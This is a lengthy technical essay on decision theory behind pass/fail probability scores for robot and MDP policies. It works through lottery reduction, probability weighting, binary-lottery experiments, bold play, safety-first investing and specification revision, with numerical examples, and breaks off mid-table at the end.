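The axiom does not make the value of a bet proportional to its probability. A person with rank-dependent utility also satisfies it, because the decision weight w(p) rises with p whatever the prizes are. Expected utility in Savage's theory requires a separate axiom, close to vNM independence.

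Bets can nevertheless give a probability its numerical value. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely results. If someone prefers betting on an event to betting on 972 of these results, but prefers betting on 973 of them to betting on the event, that person's probability for the event lies between 972/1024 and 973/1024, or about 0.95. More tosses narrow the range. Savage assumed that the world can always be divided finely enough for this. A probability of 0.95 therefore measures how likely success is, even for someone who uses it only to rank policies. Whether it also measures how good a policy is depends on comparisons other than those between single pass/fail policies.

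### Coin tosses and reduction

Suppose a designer tosses a fair coin to choose between a policy that is certain to satisfy the requirement and one that satisfies it with probability 0.25. The overall probability of satisfying it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the coin toss is better than a single policy that satisfies it with probability 0.6.

An engineer who averages logarithms picks the policy with probability 0.6 over the coin toss between policies with probabilities 1 and 0.25. The logarithms of 1 and 0.25 are 0 and −1.386, so their average is −0.693, which is lower than the logarithm of 0.6, −0.511. In effect, the engineer treats the coin toss as a policy with a satisfaction probability of only 0.5. Averaging odds instead overvalues coin tosses. A coin toss between policies with probabilities 0.99 and 0.25 has average odds of about 50, which correspond to a probability of 0.98.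 An engineer who averages odds would choose it over a policy with probability 0.95, although its overall probability is only 0.62.

Taking the logarithm does not by itself change the choice. Someone who works out the overall probability, 0.625, and then takes its logarithm gets −0.470 and still picks the coin toss. Averaging the logarithms of the two policies, however, does not reduce the two-stage lottery to its overall probability, so it violates the principle economists call the reduction of compound lotteries. For policies, this principle follows from the premise that the operator judges a policy only by its trace probabilities.

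An operator might have a reason to refuse, since someone may have to watch the robot set off after the toss with a 0.25 chance of success. If that matters, the description of the outcomes should include it. Otherwise, an operator who refuses is treating the same coin inconsistently. The model checker already multiplies and adds the probabilities of random steps inside a model, so if the designer moves the toss into the robot's program, the score becomes 0.625 again.

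Cubuktepe and Topcu's verification method deliberately departs from reduction. It applies a weighting function from cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people choose under risk, at every step of a run. In one of their examples, two actions are available in a state. Action a always leads to a state where the satisfaction probability is 0.5. Action b leads with probability 0.4 to a state where it is 0.9, and otherwise to one where it is 0.2. The true satisfaction probability is 0.5 after a and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 after b.

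Action a satisfies the specification with probability 0.5. Action b secures a probability of 0.2 and has a 0.4 chance of adding 0.7, for a total of 0.48. Weighting each total once leaves a ahead. Step-by-step weighting instead treats the 0.2 as secured after b and weights only the chance of gaining the further 0.7. With the paper's function, w(0.4) is about 0.63, so b scores 0.2 + 0.63 × 0.7 = 0.64, while a still scores 0.5. The choice switches to b, even though b is less likely to satisfy the specification. The paper also applies a curved utility to the later probabilities, and b still leads, 0.66 to 0.54.

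The resulting scores are no longer frequencies. Cubuktepe and Topcu analyse a protocol in which processes use a shared random coin to reach agreement, and compute the highest probability that it finishes with the coins not all the same. In the smallest instance, the true value is 0.108 and the weighted value is 0.315. In a larger instance, they are 0.016 and 0.212, so an engineer who read the weighted value as a forecast would expect this outcome about thirteen times too often.

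### A third outcome and a second person

A third outcome also gives the probabilities meaning beyond their order. Suppose the robot's operator can hand the parcel to a courier who brings it the next day, and the operator considers this as good as a policy with satisfaction probability 0.8. By the vNM theorem, next-day delivery then has utility 0.8. Now suppose the courier is unreliable, bringing the parcel the next day half the time and losing it otherwise. If a lost parcel is as bad as any violation, this courier has expected utility 0.4 and is as good as a policy with satisfaction probability 0.4.

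The operator's ranking of pass/fail policies does not imply any of this. Suppose the operator makes the same judgement but weights probabilities with Cubuktepe and Topcu's function. The next-day delivery is then worth w(0.8) = 0.878 and the unreliable courier w(0.5) × 0.878 = 0.613, the same as a policy with a satisfaction probability of about 0.377. If the robot offers a policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.39, this operator takes it, while one who maximises expected utility sends the courier.

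A simulation by Cubuktepe and Topcu shows how much policies can change when outcomes have more than two grades. An agent crosses a grid of 50 by 50 cells, 300 of which are obstacles, and incurs a cost of 1 for each move and 50 for hitting an obstacle. In 500 runs each, the policy optimized for ordinary expected cost crashed 41 times and the policy optimized for weighted cost crashed 6 times. The average cost of successful runs was about 38 for the first policy and about 58 for the second. The experiment does not separate the effect of weighting at each step from that of having many possible costs, and the reversal in the two-action example does not depend on costs.

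Comparisons between people raise the same question. Suppose two departments share the robot, each with its own requirement. One schedule satisfies the first department's requirement with probability 0.9 and the second's with probability 0.3. Another gives each department 0.55. The average probability is higher for the unequal schedule (0.6 against 0.55), but the average logarithm of the probability is higher for the equal one. For either department alone, the probability and its logarithm rank schedules identically. Adding probabilities across departments requires the further judgement that full satisfaction counts equally for each, because vNM utilities have no common unit between people.

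Bargaining theory requires a linear scale for utility but not a common unit between the parties. John Nash's rule selects the agreement with the highest product of the parties' gains in utility over no agreement. If no agreement means no chance of satisfaction for either department, the products are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30, so the rule selects the equal schedule. Multiplying one department's utilities by ten leaves this choice unchanged, but replacing probabilities with odds reverses it, since the products become 3.9 and 1.5.

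### Paying people in chances of a prize

Economists have used the linear scale to control for attitudes to risk in the laboratory. In the binary lottery procedure, subjects earn tickets instead of money, and each ticket raises their chance of winning one fixed prize. Smith proposed the procedure in 1961. Roth and Malouf, who proposed it independently, first used it in 1979, in games where two players bargained over how to divide the tickets.

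Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008) explain in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* that with only two prizes, the chance of winning the better one serves as expected utility, whatever the person's attitude to money. Subjects should therefore be risk neutral in lottery tickets, choosing the option with the most tickets on average. The experimenter can also induce other attitudes to risk. For example, if subjects can earn up to two points and their chance of winning is the square of half their points, they should seek risk in points.

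Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, point out that risk neutrality in tickets requires only that subjects prefer a higher chance of the prize and reduce compound lotteries. Under the same two assumptions, a subject prefers the coin toss with an overall probability of 0.625 to the policy with 0.6. The procedure tests these assumptions without requiring the rest of expected utility theory.

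Early results were encouraging. In a 1986 experiment, Berg and co-authors offered pairs of bets with equal expected values in points but different variances. Subjects with an induced aversion to risk mostly chose the lower-variance bet, and for some pairs all of them did. Subjects with an induced taste for risk nearly always chose the higher-variance bet. When subjects named selling prices for bets, the two groups' prices also differed in the predicted direction, and the difference was larger for higher-variance bets.

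In sealed-bid auctions, the results depended on the bidders' experience. With four bidders, risk-neutral theory predicts bids of three quarters of the item's value to the bidder, and people who play for money usually bid more. Berg and colleagues pooled several studies and measured how fast this overbidding grew with the value. The slope was 0.107 in money auctions. In ticket auctions, it was 0.110 for bidders who had already played for money, 0.054 for newcomers, and 0.007 when the newcomers returned for a second series. However, Cox and Oaxaca, in *Inducing risk-neutral preferences*, concluded from this type of auction data that tickets did not produce risk-neutral bidding. An auction is also a complicated test, because a bidder has to guess what others will bid and may enjoy winning for its own sake.

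Simple choices between lotteries avoid these complications. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (1995, journal version 1999), Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink had one group choose between and value lotteries with ticket prizes, while another group did the same with money prizes. The ticket group departed significantly further from risk neutrality. The difference was greater when subjects had easy access to the expected values, which should have helped them. According to Oechssler and Sofianos, this result effectively stopped experimenters from using the procedure.

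Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013), in *Inducing risk neutral preferences with binary lotteries*, revived the binary-lottery procedure with a simpler design in which some subjects made only one choice. Their subjects were generally averse to risk over money, and paying them in lottery tickets produced a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. The shift also appeared when subjects made several choices and were paid for one of them. But such a shift does not mean that most subjects maximised their chance of the prize.

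Oechssler and Sofianos measured how many did. They gave 119 subjects two standard tasks in which each token added one percentage point to the chance of winning 5 euros. In one task, subjects chose among four lotteries that a coin toss would settle:

| Lottery | Tokens for heads | Tokens for tails | Overall chance of the prize | Chance with the same average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 0.38 | 0.380 |
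| 2 | 52 | 28 | 0.40 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 72 | 16 | 0.44 | 0.339 |
| 4 | 84 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

Someone who reduces the two stages picks lottery 3, and someone who averages logarithms picks lottery 2. Only 41 subjects, or 34 per cent, chose lottery 3, while 69 chose lottery 1 or 2. The other task had ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. To maximise the chance of the prize, subjects had to pick the safer lottery in the first four choices and the riskier one in the rest. Nine subjects switched more than once and were excluded. Of the remaining 110, 19 followed this pattern, and only 11 chose as predicted in both tasks.

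The share of risk-neutral choices was about the same as in experiments at the same laboratory that paid money. For the task with ten choices, the distribution of answers did not differ significantly from that of 947 earlier subjects. The incentives were weak, since taking lottery 2 instead of lottery 3 costs 20 cents on average. Weak incentives could explain careless answers, but carelessness alone would not lead 69 subjects to choose on the cautious side and only 9 to choose lottery 4. The later journal version, *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021), again reports that fewer than half of the participants behaved as if risk neutral.

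Direct tests of reduction have also given mixed results. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, found no violations among subjects who made a single choice and played it for money. When subjects made many choices and played one at random, a model that allows violations fitted better. That payment method is itself a two-stage lottery, so it may affect the behaviour being measured. *Negative recency, randomization device choice, and reduction of compound lotteries* reports that subjects were not indifferent between real-money lotteries that reduction treats as equivalent, even with controls for difficulty in calculating the odds.

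Harrison and colleagues also used tickets to measure beliefs, which is what Savage used bets for. A subject reports a probability that a ball drawn from a cage will be red, and a scoring formula converts the report into tickets for a prize of 50 dollars. A report of 30 per cent gives a 51 per cent chance of the prize if the ball is red and a 91 per cent chance if it is white. For someone who believes that the probability of red is 0.3, the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79, and no other report gives a higher chance. A person who weights probabilities but reduces the two stages to one overall chance p also reports 30 per cent, because the report that gives the highest p also gives the highest w(p).

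A moderately risk-averse person with the same belief would report 34 if playing for money instead of tickets. In their experiment, the average report of subjects who played for tickets matched the beliefs estimated for the money group after a statistical correction for risk aversion. Neither figure directly measures what the subjects believed.

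## The attitude to risk that a pass/fail score implies

Someone who earns lottery tickets can be neutral to risk in tickets and still dislike risk in money. Likewise, an engineer's attitude to gambles over the satisfaction probability is separate from their attitude to gambles over the quantity the requirement concerns, such as time, money or distance.

Towards the probability itself, the engineer is neutral, since a coin toss between two policies scores the average of their probabilities.

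When outcomes are quantities, decision theorists infer a person's attitude to risk from the shape of the utility function. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, apply the usual classification to the total reward of a plan. A person with a linear utility function is risk-neutral. A concave function, under which each further unit adds less utility than the one before, makes a person risk-averse, like a buyer of insurance, and a convex function makes a person risk-seeking, like a buyer of lottery tickets. In their example, one plan yields 10 million dollars or nothing with equal probability, and another yields 4.5 million for certain. The gamble has the higher average, 5 million, but a person with their chosen concave utility function takes the sure amount.

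If a plan passes when it yields at least 5 million, the gamble scores 0.5 and the sure amount 0. If the target is 4 million, the gamble still scores 0.5 but the sure amount scores 1. A pass/fail utility is a step function, 0 below the target and 1 at or above it. It is neither concave nor convex, so an agent that maximizes it is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking in general.

### A thirty-minute deadline

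Suppose that a parcel must arrive within 30 minutes. If a label "late" becomes true when the thirtieth minute has passed, the formula is "not late until delivered". As a function of the delivery time t, the utility is

u(t) = 1 if t ≤ 30, and u(t) = 0 if t > 30

The courier can choose among four routes:

| Route | Delivery time in minutes | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | always 31 | 31 | 0 |
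| Ferry | 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 300 | 271 | 0.1 |
| Canal road | always 29 | 29 | 1 |
| Tunnel | 11 with probability 0.95, otherwise 31 | 12 | 0.95 |

If only the ring road and the ferry are open, a courier who maximises the score takes the ferry, even though it is four hours slower on average. The same courier chooses the canal road over the tunnel, although the tunnel is 17 minutes faster on average and at worst one minute late.

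The pattern holds for any set of routes. A sure delivery time above 30 minutes scores 0, so any gamble with some chance of arriving in time beats it, however long the delay if the gamble fails. A sure time of 30 minutes or less scores 1, which no gamble can exceed, however much time it would save. The courier's attitude to risk therefore reverses at the deadline. *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) uses a local reversal in a person's preferences over lotteries to define what it means to attach special importance to success or failure.

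The step utility also makes the courier indifferent between taking 5 minutes and taking 29, and between taking 31 minutes and taking 300. This is right if the parcel has to catch the last train of the day, which leaves after 30 minutes, but wrong if a colleague is waiting for the parcel and would like it sooner. If nobody knows exactly when the train leaves, the utility is no longer a single step.

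### Bold play

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied gamblers with a fixed target in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). Siegrist's article of the same name works through the simplest case, in which a gambler has 10 units of money and needs 20. Each bet pays even money and wins with probability 18/38 (about 0.474), the probability of red in American roulette. The gambler plays until the money reaches 20 units or runs out. In this Markov decision process, the state is the gambler's fortune, the action is the stake, and the requirement is "eventually 20 units".

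Write p for the probability of winning a bet and q for the probability of losing it. With bets of one unit, the chance of reaching a target a from a fortune x is

((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

Here q/p is 10/9, so the chance is 1.868/7.225, or about 0.259. For larger stakes, the same formula applies if one counts the money in multiples of the stake:

| Stake | Chance of reaching 20 | Average number of bets | Average final wealth |
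|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.259 | 92 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0.371 | 24 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.448 | 4 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 1 | 9.5 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every bet loses one nineteenth of its stake on average. The gambler who bets one unit at a time stakes about 92 units in all and so loses 4.8 on average, while the gambler who stakes everything once loses about 0.5.

A gambler who plays to the end has either 20 units or nothing, so the average final wealth is 20 times the chance of success. Among such gamblers, the one with the best chance of success therefore has the highest average wealth. Maximizing the step utility and maximizing average wealth lead to different choices only on whether to bet at all, since keeping the 10 units gives the highest average wealth but no chance of reaching 20.

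In the strategy Dubins and Savage called bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With 15 units and a target of 20, the gambler stakes 5. They proved that no strategy has a higher chance of success when the game is fair or unfavorable to the gambler.

The proof uses V, the chance of success under bold play, to measure how good each fortune is. The first step is to show that no single bet raises V on average. For example, V is 0.224 at 5 units, 0.474 at 10 and 0.723 at 15. If a gambler with 10 units stakes 5, the average of V after the bet is 0.474 × 0.723 + 0.526 × 0.224 = 0.461, which is less than 0.474. So under any other strategy, the average of V never rises from one bet to the next. When play ends, V is 1 at the target and 0 at ruin, so its average equals that strategy's chance of success. That chance therefore cannot exceed V at the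 starting fortune.

Chen and colleagues report in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* that Chen had earlier proved bold play optimal at even money when inflation keeps raising the target. But even without inflation, it is not the only optimal strategy. With 12 units and a target of 20, bold play stakes 8. A gambler can instead stake 2, try to reach 20 without falling below 10, and stake everything only after falling back to 10. Siegrist shows that this strategy has the same chance of success, as do infinitely many others. Some of them last much longer than bold play, but a pass/fail score does not distinguish between them.

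If the odds favour the gambler, the advice reverses. Suppose each bet wins with probability 20/38. Staking all 10 units once succeeds with probability 0.526, but bets of one unit succeed with probability 0.741 and bets of half a unit with probability 0.892. As the bets shrink, the chance of success approaches 1. The gambler has the same step utility as before, but now avoids large bets.

The reason is that further bets give intermediate fortunes a value of their own:

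| Fortune | No further bets | Roulette, bold play | Favourable game, unit bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.466 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.741 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.723 | 0.904 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each gambler can stake the 10 units on one toss of a fair coin, double or nothing. The toss gives a 0.5 chance of success, so the roulette player accepts and the player of the favourable game declines. In the favourable game, the values in the table form a concave utility for money, although the utility of the final result is still a step function. An observer who saw only the refusal might conclude that the gambler was averse to risk.

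### Safety first

Investors met the same criterion as a rule for avoiding disaster. Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, credits Roy (1952) with first proposing that decision makers try to maximise their chance of success. Roy's rule, known as safety first, fixes a level of wealth or return that would count as a disaster and makes the chance of falling to it as small as possible. An investor may know only an asset's mean return m and its standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the returns vary. For a disaster level d below the mean, the chance of a return of d or less is then at most

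σ² / (m − d)²

so the rule picks the asset with the largest ratio (m − d)/σ.

Despite its name, the criterion is cautious only when the chosen level is below the expected return. Suppose two funds have normally distributed returns that average 6 per cent, with standard deviations of 4 and 12 percentage points. An investor who wants to avoid a loss chooses the steadier fund, which loses money with probability 0.07, against 0.31 for the more volatile one. An investor who needs 10 per cent chooses the volatile fund, which reaches that level with probability 0.37, against 0.16 for the steadier one.

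### Markov decision processes with a cost limit

A policy that runs for many steps uses up its time or money gradually, and the attitude to risk it implies can change as it does so. Yu, Lin and Yan (1998) introduced Markov decision processes in which the aim is to maximise the probability that the total cost stays within a limit. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (2016), in *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations*, note that this is equivalent to using a step utility over cost. Their examples are electric car drivers, who care more about not being stranded on a motorway than about arriving a few minutes earlier, and taxi drivers with an income goal.

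The best policy in such a model depends on how much of the limit is left. Suppose a van has 30 minutes for a two-stage journey. The first stage takes 15 or 20 minutes with equal probability. For the second, the driver can take a main road that always takes 12 minutes or a shortcut that takes 6 minutes with probability 0.4 and 40 otherwise. With 15 minutes left, the main road is certain to succeed. With 10 minutes left, the main road is certain to fail and the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.4. A driver who chooses the better road for the time left therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A driver who always takes the main road succeeds with probability 0.5, and one who always takes the shortcut with probability 0.4.

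To compute such a policy, one adds the remaining budget to the state. Let P(s, b) be the best chance of success from state s with budget b. An action a that costs c(s, a) leads to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), so

P(s, b) = max over a of the sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × P(s′, b − c(s, a))

P is 1 at the goal if the budget is not negative, and 0 wherever the budget is negative. The budget gives the policy the memory it needs, as the automaton's state does in the product construction for LTL.

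Hou and colleagues study agents that see their state only through noisy observations. Some can also observe their costs, which may tell them more about their state, as a driver can learn something about the road from the battery gauge. In randomly generated problems with 100 states and a cost limit 1.5 times that of the lowest-cost fixed path, the best average chance of success was 0.205 without cost observations and 0.214 with them. Allowing negative costs, which would let an agent regain part of its budget, would make the problem undecidable, so no algorithm could solve every case.

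They also assume that the agent notices when it has exceeded the limit and then stops. For a delivery van, this would mean abandoning the parcel at the roadside in the thirty-first minute. Under this score, stopping is as good as any other action, because every continuation is worth 0. An operator who wants late parcels delivered has to add that preference, for example through a second requirement.

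### The size of a shortfall and diversification

Two objections to using the success probability as a score apply especially to money. It does not depend on the size of a shortfall, so an investment that misses its target by one euro with probability 0.05 scores the same as one that loses everything with probability 0.05. For the delivery robot, the corresponding question is whether a scrape is as bad as an injury. Diversification also need not raise the success probability.

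Suppose an investor has 100 euros and wants at least 100 back. Each loan independently repays 1.1 times the amount lent with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise. Lending everything to one borrower succeeds with probability 0.95. If the investor splits the money equally between two borrowers, both must repay, because one repayment brings in only 55 euros. The chance of success falls to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, although the average return stays the same and the chance of losing everything falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. With a hundred borrowers, the investor can absorb up to nine defaults, and the chance of success rises to about 0.97. Spreading the money can therefore lower or raise a pass/fail score, depending on the number of borrowers.

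Value at risk, which banks use to monitor their investments, has a similar defect. It is the loss that the bank exceeds with at most a fixed probability, whereas a success probability is the chance of reaching a fixed target. At 6 per cent, the single loan has a value at risk of zero, because it defaults less often than that, while the split loan has a value at risk of 45 euros. The textbook *Risk and Asset Allocation* concludes that measures of this kind fail to promote diversification.

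Brown and Sim (2007), in *Satisficing measures for analysis of risky positions*, keep the target but score investments differently. They argue that people often find it much easier to state a target than a tolerance for risk. Their satisficing measures, named after Herbert Simon's idea of looking for a good enough option, rate an investment by its ability to reach the target. Each class of these measures corresponds to a class of risk measures. One class rewards diversification, and Brown and Sim can compute the best portfolios under it efficiently.

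One can build such a measure from conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst cases instead of counting them. The score is 1 minus the smallest fraction of worst cases in which the average repayment is still 100 euros. For the single loan, the worst 55 per cent of cases consist of 5 per cent with no repayment and 50 per cent with 110 euros, and the average is 0.50 × 110 / 0.55 = 100. The score is therefore 0.45, although this is not the probability of anything the investor wants to happen. The split loan also scores 0.45, so dividing the money no longer lowers the score, and a hundred loans score higher than either.

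Replacing the success probability with another criterion does not necessarily remove the taste for gambling. *Aspirational Preferences and Their Representation by Risk Measures* describes a general family of preferences under which a person favours diversification, except among options they dislike enough, where they may prefer concentration. The gambler who needs 20 units and stakes all 10 on one bet concentrates in this way.

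### How people choose near a target

In experiments, people seem to care about both the chance of success and the amounts. Payne (2005), in *It is Whether You Win or Lose*, starts from a gamble with five equally likely results: gains of $100 and $50, nothing, and losses of $25 and $50. People can improve the gamble by adding money to one result. Adding money to the largest gain leaves the chances of winning and losing unchanged, but adding enough to the smaller loss turns it into a gain. In a study with 151 respondents, Payne found that people were keen to reduce the chance of a loss even when this lowered the expected value.

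Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, combine the two concerns. They add the overall chances of success and failure to an ordinary expected utility. With zero as the target, the value of a gamble is

Σ pᵢ v(xᵢ) + μ⁺ × P(gain) − μ⁻ × P(loss)

where pᵢ is the probability of the amount xᵢ, v is an ordinary utility for money, and the weights μ⁺ and μ⁻ are not negative. This is again an expected utility. Its utility function is v(x) + μ⁺ for gains and v(x) − μ⁻ for losses, so it jumps at the target. A satisfaction probability is the special case in which v is constant and only the jump remains.

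For example, let v(x) = x and let both weights be 20 dollars. Adding 30 dollars to the largest gain in Payne's gamble raises both its mean and its value from 15 to 21, because the chances of gain and loss are both 0.4 and the weighted terms cancel. Adding 26 dollars to the loss of 25 dollars turns it into a gain of 1 dollar. This raises the mean only to 20.2, but the chance of a gain becomes 0.6 and that of a loss 0.2, so the value is 20.2 + 12 − 4 = 28.2, and someone with these weights prefers the smaller addition.

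Zeisberger tested whether people act in this way when the choice is simple. The 141 participants in one experiment chose between two lotteries, each with four equally likely results in euros:

| Lottery | Results | Mean | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer losses | −45, +0.50, +1, +52 | 2.13 | 0.25 |
| More losses | −40, −1, −0.50, +56 | 3.63 | 0.75 |

The second lottery has a higher mean and a lower variance but also a higher chance of a loss, and 68.8 per cent of the participants chose the first. Under Diecidue and van de Ven's formula with v(x) = x, this choice requires only that the two weights total more than 3 euros. Zeisberger then moved the small middle results by a few euros so that both lotteries had the same chance of a loss. The share choosing the first lottery fell to 41.8 per cent when both chances were 0.75 and to 51.1 per cent when both were 0.25. A strongly curved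 utility for money could explain the original choice, but people with such a utility would still prefer the first lottery after the change.

In another experiment, 74 participants each saw only one lottery of this type and decided in each of 25 rounds how much of their money to invest in it. In the last ten rounds, those with the low chance of a loss invested 67.8 per cent on average, and those with the high chance 38.5 per cent. Over all 25 rounds, however, the lottery with more frequent losses gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given final amount, so anyone with a target for the end of the experiment had no reason to avoid that lottery. The participants seem to have applied a target to each round instead. An engineer faces the same choice when deciding whether a requirement covers a single delivery or a whole day's work.

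Evidence from markets is less direct. Zeisberger cites a study by Camerer and co-authors (1997), in which New York taxi drivers tried to reach a daily income target, but adds that other explanations also fit such findings. *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success, and Stock Returns* reports that shares with a high probability of success have lower expected returns, which is consistent with investors paying extra for that probability.

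*No aspiration to win?* (Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven, 2015) reports two experiments that found no support for a jump at zero, even in simple lotteries. The lotteries varied in their number of outcomes and in whether the probabilities were round numbers. According to Zeisberger, participants in these experiments stated the sure amount they considered as good as each lottery, whereas his own chose, allocated or invested. People may attend to the chance of a loss more when they choose between two lotteries than when they price one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in Zeisberger's investment experiment also saw only one lottery.

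## Whether all violations are equally bad

The pass/fail score treats a scraped wall and an injured person as the same failure. To see how much depends on this, let a clean delivery have utility 1, an injury 0, and a scrape some value m in between. The long route succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise injures someone, so its expected utility is 0.99 whatever m is. The short route has

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × m = 0.95 + 0.05m

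When m exceeds 0.8, this is more than 0.99, and the operator should take the short route. The pass/fail score is the case m = 0.

Giving a scrape a value of 0.8 means that an injury is five times as bad as a scrape, because a scrape loses 0.2 compared with a clean delivery and an injury loses 1. The long route causes one injury for every five scrapes it avoids, so it is better only if five scrapes are worse than one injury. More generally, suppose one policy fails mildly with probability q₁ and another fails severely with a smaller probability q₂. The pass/fail ranking is wrong if the severe failure is more than q₁/q₂ times as bad as the mild one.

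### A question for the operator

To choose the route, it is enough to ask the operator whether they would prefer a certain scrape or a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a clean delivery and a 20 per cent chance of an injury. The gamble has expected utility 0.8, so an operator who prefers the scrape assigns it a utility m above 0.8. Decision analysts call such a question a standard gamble. To measure m itself, the analyst varies the probability of a clean delivery until the operator is indifferent. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a probability exists.

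An operator with m = 0 would prefer any gamble with some chance of a clean delivery to the certain scrape, even if the gamble carried a 99 per cent chance of an injury. Few people who write "never hit anything" into a requirement would make that choice.

The answer applies to the routes only if the operator maximises expected utility. If the operator instead weights probabilities with Cubuktepe and Topcu's function, the routes tie when a scrape is worth about 0.77, which is the value of a gamble with a 61 per cent chance of success. The operator should then switch to the short route at 61 per cent instead of 80. Who answers also matters, because the operator pays for the wall but someone crossing the hall suffers the injury.

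Each additional kind of outcome requires another question about the person's preferences. Haddawy and Hanks call eliciting preferences over all lotteries a "daunting task" and look for regularities that reduce the work. For example, if a person's preferences about reaching a goal do not depend on how much fuel the plan uses, one can ask about the goal and the fuel separately.

### After the verdict

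As with a van that has missed its deadline, every continuation scores 0 once a robot has hit something, whether it stops, delivers the parcel anyway or goes on to hit three people. All of its actions therefore tie in the model checker's equations, and the policy the checker returns may contain any of them.

The indifference can start before any collision. If someone has locked the recipient's door for the night, the robot cannot satisfy F(delivered), so the whole formula is bound to fail and avoiding people no longer raises the score.

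Once a run has satisfied the specification, later events don't count either. If the requirement is only "eventually delivered", a collision on the way back to the charging bay doesn't change the utility.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) include this kind of indifference in an axiom in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They describe a run as a sequence of events and assume that each event either leaves a person's preferences about the rest of the run unchanged or makes the person indifferent between all continuations. They call an event terminal if it makes the person indifferent. For someone who cares only about G(not hit), the first collision is terminal.

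The operator wants to rank no collision above a collision with recovery, and a collision with recovery above one without. A single formula is only true or false, so ranking these three outcomes requires a second formula and a rule for combining the two. Recovery can be expressed as "always, if there is a hit, then eventually the robot stops and calls for help". Joining this requirement to the original formula with "and" does not help, because the first hit already makes the conjunction false. Replacing "never hit" with the recovery requirement does favour stopping, but it also counts a collision followed by a stop as a complete success.

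### Partial satisfaction and minimum violation

One such rule ranks objectives in order of priority. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, consider a robot that has to visit a set of rooms, some of which may be inaccessible. If one room is inaccessible, the pass/fail score gives the robot no credit for visiting the others. Their method first maximises the probability of finishing the task and then, where the robot cannot finish, maximises progress towards completion, so the robot still visits the rooms it can reach.

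Progress is hard to define. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska write in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off* that the measure Lacerda and colleagues use, which is based on distances in a graph, suits only tasks of the form "visit A, B and C in any order" and produces undesirable behaviour for other requirements. The delivery robot shows how such a distance can fail. In the automaton for its requirement, the position "on the way" is one step from acceptance throughout the journey, so the distance is the same at the charging bay as at the recipient's door. After a collision, no path leads to acceptance, so the distance is also the same whether the robot has scraped a wall or injured someone.

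Minimum-violation planning deals with requirements that a system may be unable to meet together. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) opens with an example in which a broken-down vehicle blocks an automated car's lane, and the car can pass only by crossing the lane boundary. The designer ranks the requirements in strict order, with collision avoidance first, and the planner looks for the manoeuvre that violates the most important ones least. The planner rounds the degrees of violation and combines them into one number by shifting bits, so that an ordinary optimisation program can minimise it.

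This encoding is exact when each manoeuvre has only one possible result, but it would not be exact for averages. Suppose that a collision adds 1,000 to the number and a lane violation adds anything up to 999. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision then adds 1 on average, so it would rank as better than a lane violation that is sure to happen and adds 5.

### Revising the specification

Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues (2015), in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, describe pass/fail satisfaction as a major limitation of temporal logics in robotics, and let users assign costs to violations instead. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska extend the method to Markov decision processes. In their example, a robot must carry a tray of dishes to the kitchen without breaking them or passing through the bedroom. An object partly blocks the direct route, so the robot succeeds there with probability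 0.6 and breaks the dishes with probability 0.4. The route through the bedroom is certain to be safe, but its satisfaction probability is 0 because it always violates the requirement to avoid the bedroom.

The user assigns a penalty to each substitution of one basic fact for another. Treating the bedroom as the common room has a penalty of 1, treating the common room as the kitchen has a penalty of 10, and most other substitutions have penalties so high that the robot never makes them. The distance of a trace from satisfaction is the smallest total penalty of substitutions that would turn it into a satisfying trace. A run through the bedroom to the kitchen has distance 1, and a run that stays in the common room has distance 10.

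The method builds a product of the model and the automaton in which every allowed substitution is an extra action. It then computes the best combinations of the probability of satisfying the revised requirement and the expected distance from the original one, and the user picks a combination. For the dishes, the main options are probability 0.6 at distance 0 and probability 1 at distance 1.

This choice is again a standard gamble. If broken dishes have utility 0, direct delivery 1 and delivery through the bedroom m, the user should send the robot through the bedroom when m exceeds 0.6, meaning that they prefer a guaranteed detour to a 60 per cent chance of direct delivery and a 40 per cent chance of broken dishes.

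In a simulation with about a hundred states, the robot had to visit three regions in a fixed order without touching an obstacle. Skipping the first, second and third region cost 1, 2 and 3. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska report four of the possible combinations:

| Probability | Expected distance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0 | Tries to visit all three regions |
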